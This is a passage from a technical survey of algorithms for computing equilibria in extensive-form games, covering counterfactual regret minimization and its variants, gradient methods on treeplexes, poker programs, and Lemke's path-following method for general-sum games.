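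Zhang and Sandholm had earlier adapted LPsparse to games. It also needs little memory, since each inner step takes time and memory proportional to the number of nonzero entries. It solved the smuggling games in under 20 seconds, but on two river endgames it ran for two hours without matching the precision that the simplex method reached in minutes. Its tentative solutions also violated the equations of the sequence form, so Zhang and Sandholm got playable strategies by setting negative weights to zero and then rescaling the moves at each information set, starting from the top of the tree. CFR has also benefited from GPUs, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup.

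A linear-programming solver is the better choice when the payoff matrix fits in memory, perhaps after compression, and the user either needs an exact answer or has no program tailored to the game. Some refinement methods for dealing with opponents' mistakes need an exact answer because they start from an exact corner of the feasible region, which CFR's approximate solutions do not provide.

It is also easy to add constraints to a linear program. Farina and Sandholm required every weight in player 1's realization plan to be 0 or 1, which gives an integer program for his best deterministic strategy. This problem is NP-hard, but with the compressed matrix Gurobi found provably near-optimal strategies for all eight river endgames, four of them with fewer bet sizes. Most runs took from ten minutes to just over an hour, and one took 17 hours. Each of these deterministic strategies guarantees player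 1 at least 98.26% of the value of the endgame.

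## How do iterative methods use the same representation?

Iterative methods start with an arbitrary realization plan for each player and improve both plans over many rounds. They approach an equilibrium instead of computing one exactly. The problem they solve is the one behind the linear program:

min over *y* in *Y* of max over *x* in *X* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*,

where *X* and *Y* are the players' treeplexes. Optimizers call this a saddle-point problem, because at a solution the payoff is a maximum in player 1's direction and a minimum in player 2's.

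A linear-programming solver needs the whole matrix *A*, at least in compressed form, but an iterative method needs only the products *Ay* and *A*ᵀ*x*, which give the value of each sequence against the opponent's current plan. A program can compute these products in one pass through the tree, generating the nodes from the game's rules as it goes. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) points out that such a program keeps only one or two strategies per player in memory, and that a strategy is usually far smaller than the tree. One simplified version of Texas hold'em has 1.65 trillion game states but only 57 million information sets.

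The duality gap measures progress by the total amount the players could still gain by switching to best responses. For a pair of strategies *x*, *y*, it is the most player 1 could earn against *y* minus the least player 1 could earn with *x*. The gap is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium, and half the gap is the average exploitability of the two strategies.

### Regret and average play

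Suppose the players use the plans *x*₁, *y*₁ in round 1, *x*₂, *y*₂ in round 2, and so on for *T* rounds. A player's regret is the extra amount he would have earned in total with the best single plan in hindsight:

- Reg₁ = max over *x* of Σ *x*ᵀ*Ay*ₜ − Σ *x*ₜᵀ*Ay*ₜ
- Reg₂ = Σ *x*ₜᵀ*Ay*ₜ − min over *y* of Σ *x*ₜᵀ*Ay*

When we add the two, the payoffs from actual play cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoff is linear in each plan, so playing *x* against every *y*ₜ in turn earns *T* times as much as playing it once against their average, *ȳ*. The same holds for player 2 and the average *x̄*. Therefore

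(Reg₁ + Reg₂)/*T* = max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Aȳ* − min over *y* of *x̄*ᵀ*Ay*.

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average plans. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) starts from this identity. If both regrets grow more slowly than *T*, the average plans approach equilibrium, even if the plans in individual rounds keep cycling.

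The identity holds for averages of realization plans but not for averages of behavior probabilities. In the example with twelve leaves, suppose chance has picked *a* and player 2 always answers with *q*. Player 1 then gets 5 for *L*, 20 for *R* followed by *U*, and −5 for *R* followed by *V*. In round 1 he plays *R* with probability 0.9 and always follows it with *U*. In round 2 he plays *R* with probability 0.1 and always follows it with *V*.

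| | Weight of *L* | Weight of *RU* | Weight of *RV* | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Round 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Average of the plans | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 11.25 |
| Average of the move probabilities | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

The average plan earns 11.25, the average of the two rounds. Averaging the move probabilities instead gives *U* and *V* equal chances after *R*, although player 1 seldom reached that choice when he favored *V*. The correct probability of *U* is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Equivalently, one can average the move probabilities at each information set, weighting each round by the probability that the player's own moves led there.

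### Counterfactual regret minimization

Simple methods keep regret low when a player picks one of a few moves. Applying them to pure strategies would again require a list of exponentially many strategies. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead places a separate small learner at each information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*.

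For player 1, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute *Ay* for player 2's current plan *y*.
2. Work up from the last information sets. The value of a move is its entry in *Ay* plus the values of the information sets that can come next. The value of an information set is the average of its moves' values, weighted by player 1's current probabilities.
3. At each information set, subtract its value from the value of each move, and add the difference to that move's accumulated regret.
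4. In the next round, play each move with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, play all moves equally often.

Player 2 does the same with −*A*ᵀ*x*. Step 2 is the backward induction that finds a best response, except that it takes an average instead of the maximum. The values include the probabilities of chance moves and of the opponent's moves, but not those of the player's own earlier moves. They are called "counterfactual" because they describe what would happen if the player tried to reach the information set. Step 4 is Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching rule.

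Low regret at every information set guarantees low regret overall. Player 1's current strategy can be changed into any other plan *x*\* one information set at a time, from the top of the tree down. Switching at *h* changes his payoff by the difference in value between the new and old mixtures of moves there, multiplied by *x*\*(σ(*h*)), the probability that *x*\* plays his moves leading to *h*. These changes add up to the exact difference in payoff between the two strategies. Over many rounds, the total regret is therefore at most a sum of local regrets with weights between 0 and 1.

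Regret matching keeps the local regrets low for a geometric reason. The average of the new regrets, weighted by the current probabilities, is always zero. Because those probabilities are proportional to the positive accumulated regrets, the vector of new regrets is perpendicular to the vector of positive accumulated ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the accumulated vector then grows by at most the squared length of the new one in each round, so after *T* rounds the length is at most proportional to √*T*. For a player with |*I*| information sets, at most *m* moves at each, and payoffs in a range of width Δ, Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the average regret per round is at most

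Δ·|*I*|·√*m*/√*T*.

### Six rounds of the bluffing game

In the first round of the bluffing game, player 1 bets half the time with each card, and player 2 calls half the time. With an ace, a bet is worth ½·(½·2 + ½·1) = 3/4, where the first ½ is the probability of being dealt the ace. A check is worth 1/2 and the current mixture is worth 5/8, so betting has a regret of 1/8 and checking has a regret of −1/8. With a queen, a bet is worth ½·(½·(−2) + ½·1) = −1/4 and a check is worth −1/2, so the regrets are again 1/8 and −1/8.

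Player 1 bets with an ace in a quarter of all deals and with a queen in another quarter. For player 2, calling is worth ¼·(−2) + ¼·2 = 0 and folding is worth −1/2. Her regrets are 1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding. In round 2, player 1 therefore bets with every card and player 2 always calls.

The next table continues from there. It leaves out the ace, which player 1 always bets from round 2 on. The regrets are the totals at the end of each round.

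| Round | Bets queen | Calls | Regret: bet queen | Regret: check queen | Regret: call | Regret: fold | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.125 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.625 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.18 |
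| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.17 |

Since neither player moves twice, the gap is the sum of the largest regret at each information set, divided by the number of rounds. After round 6 it is (0.125 + 0.5 + 0.375)/6 ≈ 0.17, where 0.125 is the regret for the ace. Player 1 currently never bluffs and player 2 always calls, which is still far from equilibrium. Averaged over the rounds, however, player 1 has bet 29% of his queens, close to the equilibrium rate of one in three. Player 2 has called 92% of the time, compared with an equilibrium rate of two in three.

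The theoretical bound on the gap after six rounds is about 6.9, roughly 40 times the actual gap. The bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after almost three million rounds. CFR usually converges much faster than its bound implies, which is part of why people kept using it when other methods had stronger theoretical guarantees.

### Carrying less of the past

From round 3 on, player 2 would do better to fold, but she keeps calling until round 7 because her regret for folding must first rise from −1.25. Tammelin's CFR⁺ (2014) removes this delay by resetting negative regrets to zero after every round. With this change alone, player 2 would start to fold in round 4. CFR⁺ also gives later rounds more weight in the average and updates the players alternately, so that player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just computed.

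Later variants change how the regrets accumulate. Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets a little in each round. Predictive CFR⁺ temporarily counts the latest regrets twice when choosing the next strategy, on the assumption that the next round will resemble the last one.

Alternation often speeds up the computation by a factor of ten to a hundred, and nobody has fully explained why. The speedup cannot come only from player 2 seeing player 1's next strategy, a popular explanation that likens alternation to prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, compared two versions of the algorithm on a family of games with two moves per player. In both, player 2 received player 1's new strategy. In one version she added the resulting regrets to her permanent totals, as alternation does, and in the other she used them for a single prediction and then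 discarded them. The predictive version ended with a duality gap 5 to 154 times as large.

### Sampling and the poker programs

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit Texas hold'em, after grouping hands into classes to make the game smaller. A full pass through the largest tree would still have been too slow, so they sampled the chance moves in each iteration and updated only the part of the tree that those cards could reach. In the largest game, that part had 18,496 states.

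| Classes per betting round | Game states | Rounds of CFR | Hours | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326 (four processors) | 2.2 |

The last column is in thousandths of a small bet per hand and applies only within the simplified game. A player who always folds loses 750 of these units per hand. After 200 million rounds, the program had visited each state of the largest game fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet exploitability was below 13. This game was over 100,000 times as large as the abstract poker games that Billings and colleagues had solved by linear programming.

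Monte Carlo CFR generalizes the idea to other ways of sampling by replacing the exact regrets with random estimates that are correct on average. In the bluffing game, for example, the algorithm can deal a single card per round and drop the factor of 1/2 for the deal. Each change to the ace's regrets is then twice as large but happens half as often. Sampling adds some noise, but Farina and colleagues show that, except with probability *p*, the added regret is at most proportional to √log(1/*p*), whereas the earlier bound grew with √(1/*p*). When *p* is one in a million, the first factor is about 4 and the second is 1,000. Their analysis also covers sampled versions of other methods, some of which beat Monte Carlo CFR in their experiments.

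The best-known poker programs use these algorithms. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used CFR⁺ to compute a nearly optimal strategy for two-player limit hold'em, played by their program Cepheus. According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026), Bowling's team split the game tree after the second betting round. One computer handled the top part and sent probabilities to the computers handling the subtrees, which sent values back.

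No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is far too large for even a modest number of full passes. Libratus therefore used Monte Carlo CFR to compute a rough strategy for the whole game, as did Pluribus, a later program that beat professionals at six-player tables. During play, both programs refined this strategy by using full passes to solve the smaller game that remained. The equilibrium guarantee did not apply to Pluribus, because the proof that regrets bound the gap holds only for two players with opposed interests.

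The methods are also used beyond poker. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this variant, uses alternating predictive CFR⁺ to solve its games.

### Gradient steps on a treeplex

Unlike CFR, first-order methods treat the treeplex as a single set. They take the gradient of the payoff, which for player 1 is *Ay*, and move the whole plan in that direction. But the new point usually violates the sequence-form equations, and finding the nearest valid plan in Euclidean distance means solving a quadratic program in every round.

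Hoda, Gilpin and Peña found a way around this with dilated distance-generating functions. A distance-generating function is a bowl-shaped function *d* that penalizes extreme plans. Given a vector *g* of payoffs for the sequences, the next plan maximizes

η·*g*ᵀ*x* − *d*(*x*),

where η is a step size. To build a dilated function, take a simple function of the move probabilities at each information set, multiply it by the weight of the sequence leading there, and add up the results. With entropy as the simple function,

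*d*(*x*) = Σ over *h* of *x*(σ(*h*)) · Σ over *c* of *b*(*c*)·log *b*(*c*), with *b*(*c*) = *x*(σ(*h*)*c*)/*x*(σ(*h*)).

Because of the multiplication, the maximization can proceed from the last decisions upward. The best achievable result at *h* is a fixed number times *x*(σ(*h*)), so it can count as an additional payoff for the sequence σ(*h*). The fixed number is the logarithm of the sum of *e*^(value) over the moves, which is a smooth approximation of the maximum, and the move probabilities are proportional to *e*^(value). Waugh and Bagnell (2014) describe the procedure in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* as a best-response computation with this "softmax" in place of the maximum.

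In the worked example against *p* and *s*, *RU* is worth 2.5 and *RV* 3.75. With η = 1, player 1 chooses *V* after *R* with probability *e*^3.75/(*e*^2.5 + *e*^3.75) ≈ 0.78. The smooth maximum of the two values is about 4.00, which is the value of *R*. Since *L* is worth 1.25, he plays *R* with probability 0.94. At the other information set, *D* is worth 5 more than *C*, so he plays *D* with probability 0.993. A best response would make all three choices with certainty, and a larger η brings his strategy closer to a best response.

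CFR and the first-order methods developed separately, as rival approaches in the annual computer poker competition. Waugh and Bagnell showed that they are closely related. At a single decision, regret matching is a gradient method, with a squared length in place of entropy and a step size determined by the accumulated regrets. On a tree, the methods differ mainly in how they evaluate later decisions. The gradient method Waugh and Bagnell study evaluates them against the opponent's average strategy, while CFR adds up values computed against each round's current strategy.

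The guarantees depend on the choice of *d* through a ratio, the spread of *d* over the treeplex divided by how strongly it curves, and a smaller ratio is better. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) proves a ratio of ln |*V*| for the function above, where |*V*| is the number of reduced pure strategies. An earlier dilated function had a ratio that grew with the square of the number of sequences a single pure strategy can use. In the nine-move games with 65,536 reduced strategies for player 1, the two ratios are about 11 and 289, apart from constant factors. The paper also proves a lower bound on the regret of every method, which implies that no other distance-generating function can improve on the ln |*V*| ratio by more than logarithmic factors.

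Mirror descent with this function produces the same strategies as a classical learning rule that multiplies the probability of each reduced pure strategy by an exponential of its payoff. The treeplex therefore makes it possible to run this rule without writing out the exponentially long list of reduced pure strategies.

### Fast in theory, fast in practice

CFR guarantees that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds. Several first-order methods guarantee 1/*T*, so each digit takes 10 times as many. Nemirovski's mirror-prox algorithm (2004) and Nesterov's excessive gap technique (2005) were the first. No method that averages all rounds equally can do better than 1/*T* in the worst case.

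A later way to reach the 1/*T* rate is optimism, in which each player assumes that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. If a player's plan moves only a little in each round, the player's regret is at most a constant, plus a term for how much the payoffs changed from round to round, minus a term for how much the player's own plan changed. Player 1's payoffs change only when player 2's plan does, so with a suitable step size, the term subtracted in player 2's bound cancels the term added in player 1's, and vice versa. The sum of the regrets therefore stays below a constant, and the gap of the averages falls like 1/*T*.

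In practice, CFR variants with the weaker guarantee were still faster on large games. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this speed to scale invariance, an idea they take from Chakrabarti and colleagues. If play reaches an information set only once in a thousand deals, its payoffs are weighted a thousand times less than those near the root, so a single step size cannot suit both. Regret matching has no step size, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant does not change the strategies it produces.

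The worst-case theory was not wrong, however. Predictive regret matching⁺, the rule inside predictive CFR⁺, slows down to about 1/√*T* on this small game if both players update at once:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the length of the vector of accumulated regrets. The longer the vector, the less a new regret changes the strategy, so its length works like the inverse of a step size. In this game the vector can shrink, which lets a player's strategy change abruptly and makes it hard for the opponent to predict. They modified the rule so that the length never decreases and obtained the 1/*T* guarantee without a step size to tune. They also gave ordinary gradient descent a step size that adapts to past prediction errors, and it performed about as well, so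 regret matching may work well only because it takes steps of the right size.

The proof for CFR on game trees requires an equilibrium in which each player's plan gives positive weight to the sequence leading to each of that player's information sets. The bluffing game meets this condition because neither player has an earlier move that could rule out an information set. The constants can depend on the smallest of these weights and may be very large.

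Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, studied alternating updates, which practical solvers had used for over a decade with little theory behind them. Their change, even simpler than the one by Zhang and colleagues, is to add only half of the latest regrets as the prediction instead of all of them. With alternation, this rule guarantees a 1/*T* convergence rate for games given by a payoff table. One half is the only fixed fraction that always satisfies the condition in their proof, though other fractions might still converge quickly.

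They then used six such rules inside CFR on 15 tree games, including poker, liar's dice, battleship and endgames of no-limit hold'em. They recorded how long each rule took to reach an exploitability of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, and kept the 33 cases in which at least three of the six reached the target level. Ties count for every method involved.

| Variant of alternating CFR | Fastest | Among the top three |
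|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 24 |
| Full prediction (predictive CFR⁺) | 5 | 21 |
| Discounting | 5 | 8 |
| Discounting with prediction | 3 | 11 |
| Regret vector never shrinks | 0 | 9 |

Results for individual games varied widely around the average. In a pursuit game, full prediction ran for more than 300 times as many rounds as half prediction needed to reach the strictest target, and still had not reached it. In battleship, full prediction needed only about a third as many rounds as half prediction. Discounting was fastest on the hold'em endgames but did poorly elsewhere, so results from poker are a weak guide to other games. The method whose regret vector never shrinks also has a 1/*T* guarantee, but the extra calculation in each round slowed it down.

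### Can one skip the average?

The average includes the poor strategies from early rounds, and the program has to store it alongside the current strategy. Neither problem arises when the strategies themselves converge to an equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. In many games, they also converge faster than the averages.

Optimistic gradient methods have this property. *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (Piliouras, Sim and colleagues, 2022) proves it for networks in which many players each play two-player extensive-form games with their neighbors and all payoffs sum to zero. The iterates' distance to equilibrium shrinks geometrically, by a factor that depends on the game, while their averages converge at a rate of 1/*T*. Similar results already existed for a single two-player game.

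For regret matching, the order of updates can determine whether the strategies converge at all. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, worse move whose only purpose is to push the players away from their starting point. With half prediction and alternating updates, both players converge to the equilibrium, which plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. If they update at the same time, the gap of their current strategies eventually stays near or above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. With alternation, the strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every payoff table, even one with many equilibria. However, the proven rate is only 1/√*T*, and it applies to the best round so far.

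Zhang and colleagues got better results than this in experiments on tree games, where most of the methods they ran appeared to converge geometrically. They could not explain why. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) addresses this question. According to Li and Huang's summary, a version of regret matching that evaluates the payoffs twice per round converges geometrically, provided the regret vector stops growing. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) studies the versions that evaluate the payoffs once per round, which takes less computation.

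### Graphics processors and neural networks

CFR works by making passes through a tree, so it did not at first suit graphics processors, which are fastest when they do the same operation on many numbers at once. Kim and Sandholm rewrote it as a series of multiplications by sparse matrices, one for each level of a player's decision tree. They used the sequence form, in which each player's learner works only on that player's decisions, and a single product with the payoff matrix connects the two learners. Their version gives the same strategies as the usual one.

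On a graphics processor, the new program was up to 18,889 times faster than the Python version of CFR in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library, and up to 3,413 times faster than its C++ version. These comparisons favor the new program because OpenSpiel's code prioritizes readability over speed. According to *GPU-CFR*, the new program still took longer per round than an optimized solver on an ordinary processor.

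*GPU-CFR* gets its own speedup by working out the order of operations before the first round, which is possible because only the numbers change between rounds. It completes about 2,500 rounds per second on a no-limit hold'em endgame that starts with one shared card still to come. Most of the speedup comes from fixing the order in advance. Even on eight threads of an ordinary processor, the program was 2 to 51 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program was on a graphics processor.

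The table of regrets can be too big to store, however fast each pass is. Deep CFR and its successors replace it with a neural network that estimates the regrets from a description of each situation, so what the network learns at one information set carries over to similar ones. The estimates contain errors that the table does not have, and researchers still use CFR with an exact table as the standard for checking them.

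## What does the sequence form offer when interests are not opposed?

The linear program and the convergence guarantees of the iterative methods depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the sequence form still describes strategies and payoffs compactly, but the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem (LCP). Algorithms that follow a path to a solution can solve games whose trees have about a thousand nodes, but no known method is fast on every game.

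### Two best responses at once

The equations for realization plans don't involve payoffs, so they are the same as in the zero-sum case. The payoffs now fill two matrices, *A* for player 1 and *B* for player 2. Each player's best response to a fixed plan of the opponent still solves a linear program. The dual of that program assigns values to the player's information sets, written *u* for player 1 and *v* for player 2.

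The two players' problems no longer merge into one linear program, so an equilibrium has to satisfy the optimality conditions of both at once:

- *Ex* = *e*, *Fy* = *f*, *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0
- *r* = *E*ᵀ*u* − *Ay* ≥ 0
- *s* = *F*ᵀ*v* − *B*ᵀ*x* ≥ 0
- *x*ᵀ*r* = 0 and *y*ᵀ*s* = 0.

The vectors *r* and *s* contain the gap in each sequence's inequality. The last line is complementary slackness for both players, so every sequence has a weight of zero or a gap of zero. Players therefore use only best-response sequences.

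Adding the two products shows what zero-sum games have in their favor:

*x*ᵀ*r* + *y*ᵀ*s* = *e*ᵀ*u* + *f*ᵀ*v* − *x*ᵀ(*A* + *B*)*y*.

An equilibrium makes this sum zero, its smallest possible value. If *B* = −*A*, the last term vanishes, and minimizing the rest is a linear program. Otherwise, the last term remains, and the objective is not linear because that term contains products of the two players' weights.

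### A game with three kinds of equilibrium

Von Stengel and colleagues work through a small example. Player 1 chooses *L* or *R*, and after *R* he chooses *S* or *T*. After *S*, chance moves left or right with equal probability. Player 2 then moves without knowing exactly what happened. She cannot tell the first two rows of this table apart, or the last two:

| Before player 2's move | Her first option | Her second option |
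|---|---|---|
| *L* | *a*: 11, 3 | *b*: 3, 0 |
| *R*, *S*, chance left | *a*: 0, 0 | *b*: 0, 10 |
| *R*, *S*, chance right | *c*: 0, 4 | *d*: 24, 0 |
| *R*, *T* | *c*: 6, 0 | *d*: 0, 1 |

Each pair of numbers gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's. The inequalities for the sequences that end in payoffs are:

- *u*(*LR*) ≥ 11·*y*(*a*) + 3·*y*(*b*), from *L*
- *u*(*ST*) ≥ 12·*y*(*d*), from *RS*, and *u*(*ST*) ≥ 6·*y*(*c*), from *RT*
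- *v*(*ab*) ≥ 3·*x*(*L*), from *a*, and *v*(*ab*) ≥ 5·*x*(*RS*), from *b*
- *v*(*cd*) ≥ 2·*x*(*RS*), from *c*, and *v*(*cd*) ≥ *x*(*RT*), from *d*.

The inequality for *R* adds *u*(*LR*) ≥ *u*(*ST*). Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, lists three types of equilibrium for this game:

| | *L*, *RS*, *RT* | *a*, *b* | *c*, *d* | Payoffs |
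|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | *c* at least 1/12 | 11, 3 |
| Second | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 4, 7/3 |
| Third | 5/14, 3/14, 3/7 | 1/8, 7/8 | 2/3, 1/3 | 4, 3/2 |

In the second equilibrium, *RS* and *RT* both give player 1 a payoff of 4, while *L* would give him 3. *L* has a gap of 1 and therefore weight zero. In the third equilibrium, all three give him 4, so he can mix them.

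Unlike the equilibria of a zero-sum game, these equilibria differ in value, and the first is best for both players. If player 1 plays *L*, as in the first equilibrium, while player 2 follows her plan from the second, player 1 gets only 3 and player 2 gets 0.

### Lemke's path

If we knew which of the two quantities is zero for each sequence, only linear constraints would remain. The example has eight nonempty sequences and so 2⁸ = 256 combinations to try, and each further sequence doubles the number. Lemke's algorithm avoids trying them all by following a path:

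1. Add an artificial variable *z*₀ that relaxes the constraints enough for an easy starting solution.
2. Let one variable rise from zero while the others adjust to keep the equations true, until one of them reaches zero.
3. If that variable is a sequence's gap, let the sequence's weight rise next. If it is a weight, let the gap rise.
4. Repeat until *z*₀ reaches zero. The original constraints then hold, and the result is an equilibrium.

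Each repetition of steps 2 and 3 is a pivot. Once the path has started, the rule determines every pivot, so the path cannot fork. It cannot return to an earlier position, because that position would have three neighbors instead of two (or, at the start, two instead of one). There are finitely many positions, so the path must end. Ties can make the next pivot ambiguous, but a fixed tie-breaking rule prevents this.

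In some LCPs, however, the path ends without a solution because the rising variable can grow without bound and never drive another to zero. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel gave a very technical proof in 1996 that this does not happen in the sequence form if *z*₀ relaxes every constraint by the same amount.

The older Lemke–Howson algorithm needs no artificial variable, but it relies on a shortcut available only in the normal form, where each player has one best-response payoff and one equation requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. After making all payoffs positive, one can fix the best-response payoff at 1, drop the equation, and rescale the resulting weights into probabilities at the end. The algorithm can then start with all weights at zero and raise one of them.

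In the sequence form, each information set has its own value, and no single rescaling sets them all to 1. The weights also depend on each other. Player 1 cannot put weight on *RS* without putting weight on *R*, and a player with parallel information sets needs a move at each of them. Several weights may therefore have to become positive at the same time, which a rule that raises one at a time does not allow.

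### Starting from a belief

Von Stengel and colleagues' 2002 method is a version of Lemke's algorithm that starts from any pair of realization plans *p* and *q*. At each point on the path, player 1's plan is a mixture with weight *z*₀ on *p* and weight 1 − *z*₀ on a best response to player 2's current mixture. Player 2 mixes *q* with a best response in the same way. The path starts at *z*₀ = 1, where both players follow the starting plans, and ends at *z*₀ = 0, where each player's plan is a best response to the other's, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

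These mixtures are always valid realization plans, so the path stays inside the players' treeplexes. Because the treeplexes are bounded, no variable can grow without bound, which makes it much simpler to prove that the algorithm finds an equilibrium.

Harsanyi and Selten's linear tracing procedure (1988) also gives an interpretation of the path, in which the starting plans are the players' prior beliefs about each other. Each player responds to the prior and then gradually revises it to account for the other's response.

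In the example, suppose the prior gives *L*, *RS* and *RT* weights of 3/10, 7/20 and 7/20, while player 2 chooses *a* and *c* with probability 1/3 each. Against this prior, *RS* earns player 1 a payoff of 8, compared with 17/3 for *L* and 2 for *RT*. Player 2's best response is *b* and *c*. The path then has five steps:

| Step | Change | Prior's weight *z*₀ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The players shift toward *RS*, *b* and *c* until *L* is as good as *RS* | 9/16 ≈ 0.56 |
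| 2 | Player 1 moves weight from *RS* to *L* until *a* is as good as *b* | 0.56 |
| 3 | Player 2 begins to use *a*, and player 1 stops choosing *RS* as a response | 60/77 ≈ 0.78 |
| 4 | Player 2 replaces *b* with *a* | 0.78 |
| 5 | The prior fades, leaving *L*, *a* and *c* | 0 |

In step 1, *RS* becomes less attractive because it is worthwhile only when player 2 chooses *d*, which she does less and less often. In step 3, the prior temporarily regains weight. Player 2's use of *a* makes *L* more attractive, so *d* has to become more likely to keep *RS* equally good, and at this stage she plays *d* only because of the prior. By allowing such reversals, the method always reaches an equilibrium, while optimization methods that require local progress can get stuck.

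A different prior can lead to a different equilibrium. If player 2's prior probability of *a* is 1/8 instead of 1/3, the path ends at the second equilibrium. No path from a prior ends at the third, because its index, a positive or negative sign attached to an equilibrium, is negative. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows that the two ends of a Lemke–Howson path have opposite index. The same holds here, and a path from a prior always ends at an equilibrium with positive index.

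The algorithm can still reach the third equilibrium indirectly. With the original prior, the path from the start ends at the first equilibrium, so the second must lie on another path. If the algorithm starts at the second equilibrium and lets *z*₀ rise from zero, it follows that path until *z*₀ reaches 3/8, then turns back and arrives at the third equilibrium.

If the starting plans give every sequence positive weight, the equilibrium at the end is normal-form perfect, so neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. On the last stretch of the path, the opponent's mixture still includes every sequence because the starting plan is part of it. The final plan is a best response to all these mixtures, and a weakly dominated strategy cannot be. The 1996 version of the algorithm does not guarantee this.

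### Tests against the normal form

Von Stengel and colleagues tested the method on the games of alternating moves described earlier, with random whole numbers from 1 to 100 as payoffs. They ran each game from 100 starting points on a 400 MHz Pentium, and used the same path method on the reduced normal form for comparison. These are the averages:

| Moves in a play | Normal form: seconds | Sequence form: seconds | Normal form: pivots | Sequence form: pivots |
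|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.142 | 10 | 46 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 15 | 94 |
| 7 | 25.4 | 6.0 | 21 | 192 |
| 8 | too large | 49.8 | – | 398 |
| 9 | too large | 464 | – | 984 |

The sequence form needs more pivots than the normal form because each one changes a single move, while a pivot in the normal form can change a whole plan. But each sequence-form pivot updates a much smaller table. The number of pivots grew roughly in proportion to the tree's size, as it usually does for the simplex method on zero-sum games, and the running time grew roughly with the cube of that size.

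Part of the running time goes into exact arithmetic, because Lemke's algorithm is unstable with rounded numbers. The algorithm also needs exact numbers to recognize ties, which are common in game trees even when the payoffs are random. In the first equilibrium of the example, player 1 always plays *L*, so player 2 never has to choose between *c* and *d*, and the weight and the gap of *d* are both zero.

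With nine moves, the 100 starting points led to an average of 99 different equilibria per game, but these produced only 22 different distributions over the leaves. Many of the equilibria differed only in moves that were never reached. Most used few or no random choices, which von Stengel and colleagues attribute to the random payoffs. Games designed to require bluffing could therefore behave differently.

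### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

These results do not guarantee fast computation, because the path can be exponentially long in specially constructed games. In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could find an equilibrium of a general-sum game.

The answer involves the class PPAD, which Papadimitriou defined in the same year. Its central problem concerns a huge network of one-way links, where each node has at most one link in and one link out. A short program computes the neighbors of any node. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node must exist, but following the path to it could take exponentially many steps. Lemke's algorithm works on a problem of this kind, where the nodes are positions and the links are pivots.

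Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game in normal form is PPAD-complete, building on work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou on games with more players. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD, including finding approximate fixed points of continuous functions, for which researchers have long sought such an algorithm without success.

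Finding an equilibrium is at least as hard for game trees as for payoff tables, because every payoff table has an equivalent tree of about the same size. The sequence form shows that it is no harder, in the sense that the problem for trees also belongs to PPAD, because each position on Lemke's path has a short description and each pivot takes polynomial time. Results about tables alone would not show this, since a tree's payoff table may be exponentially large.

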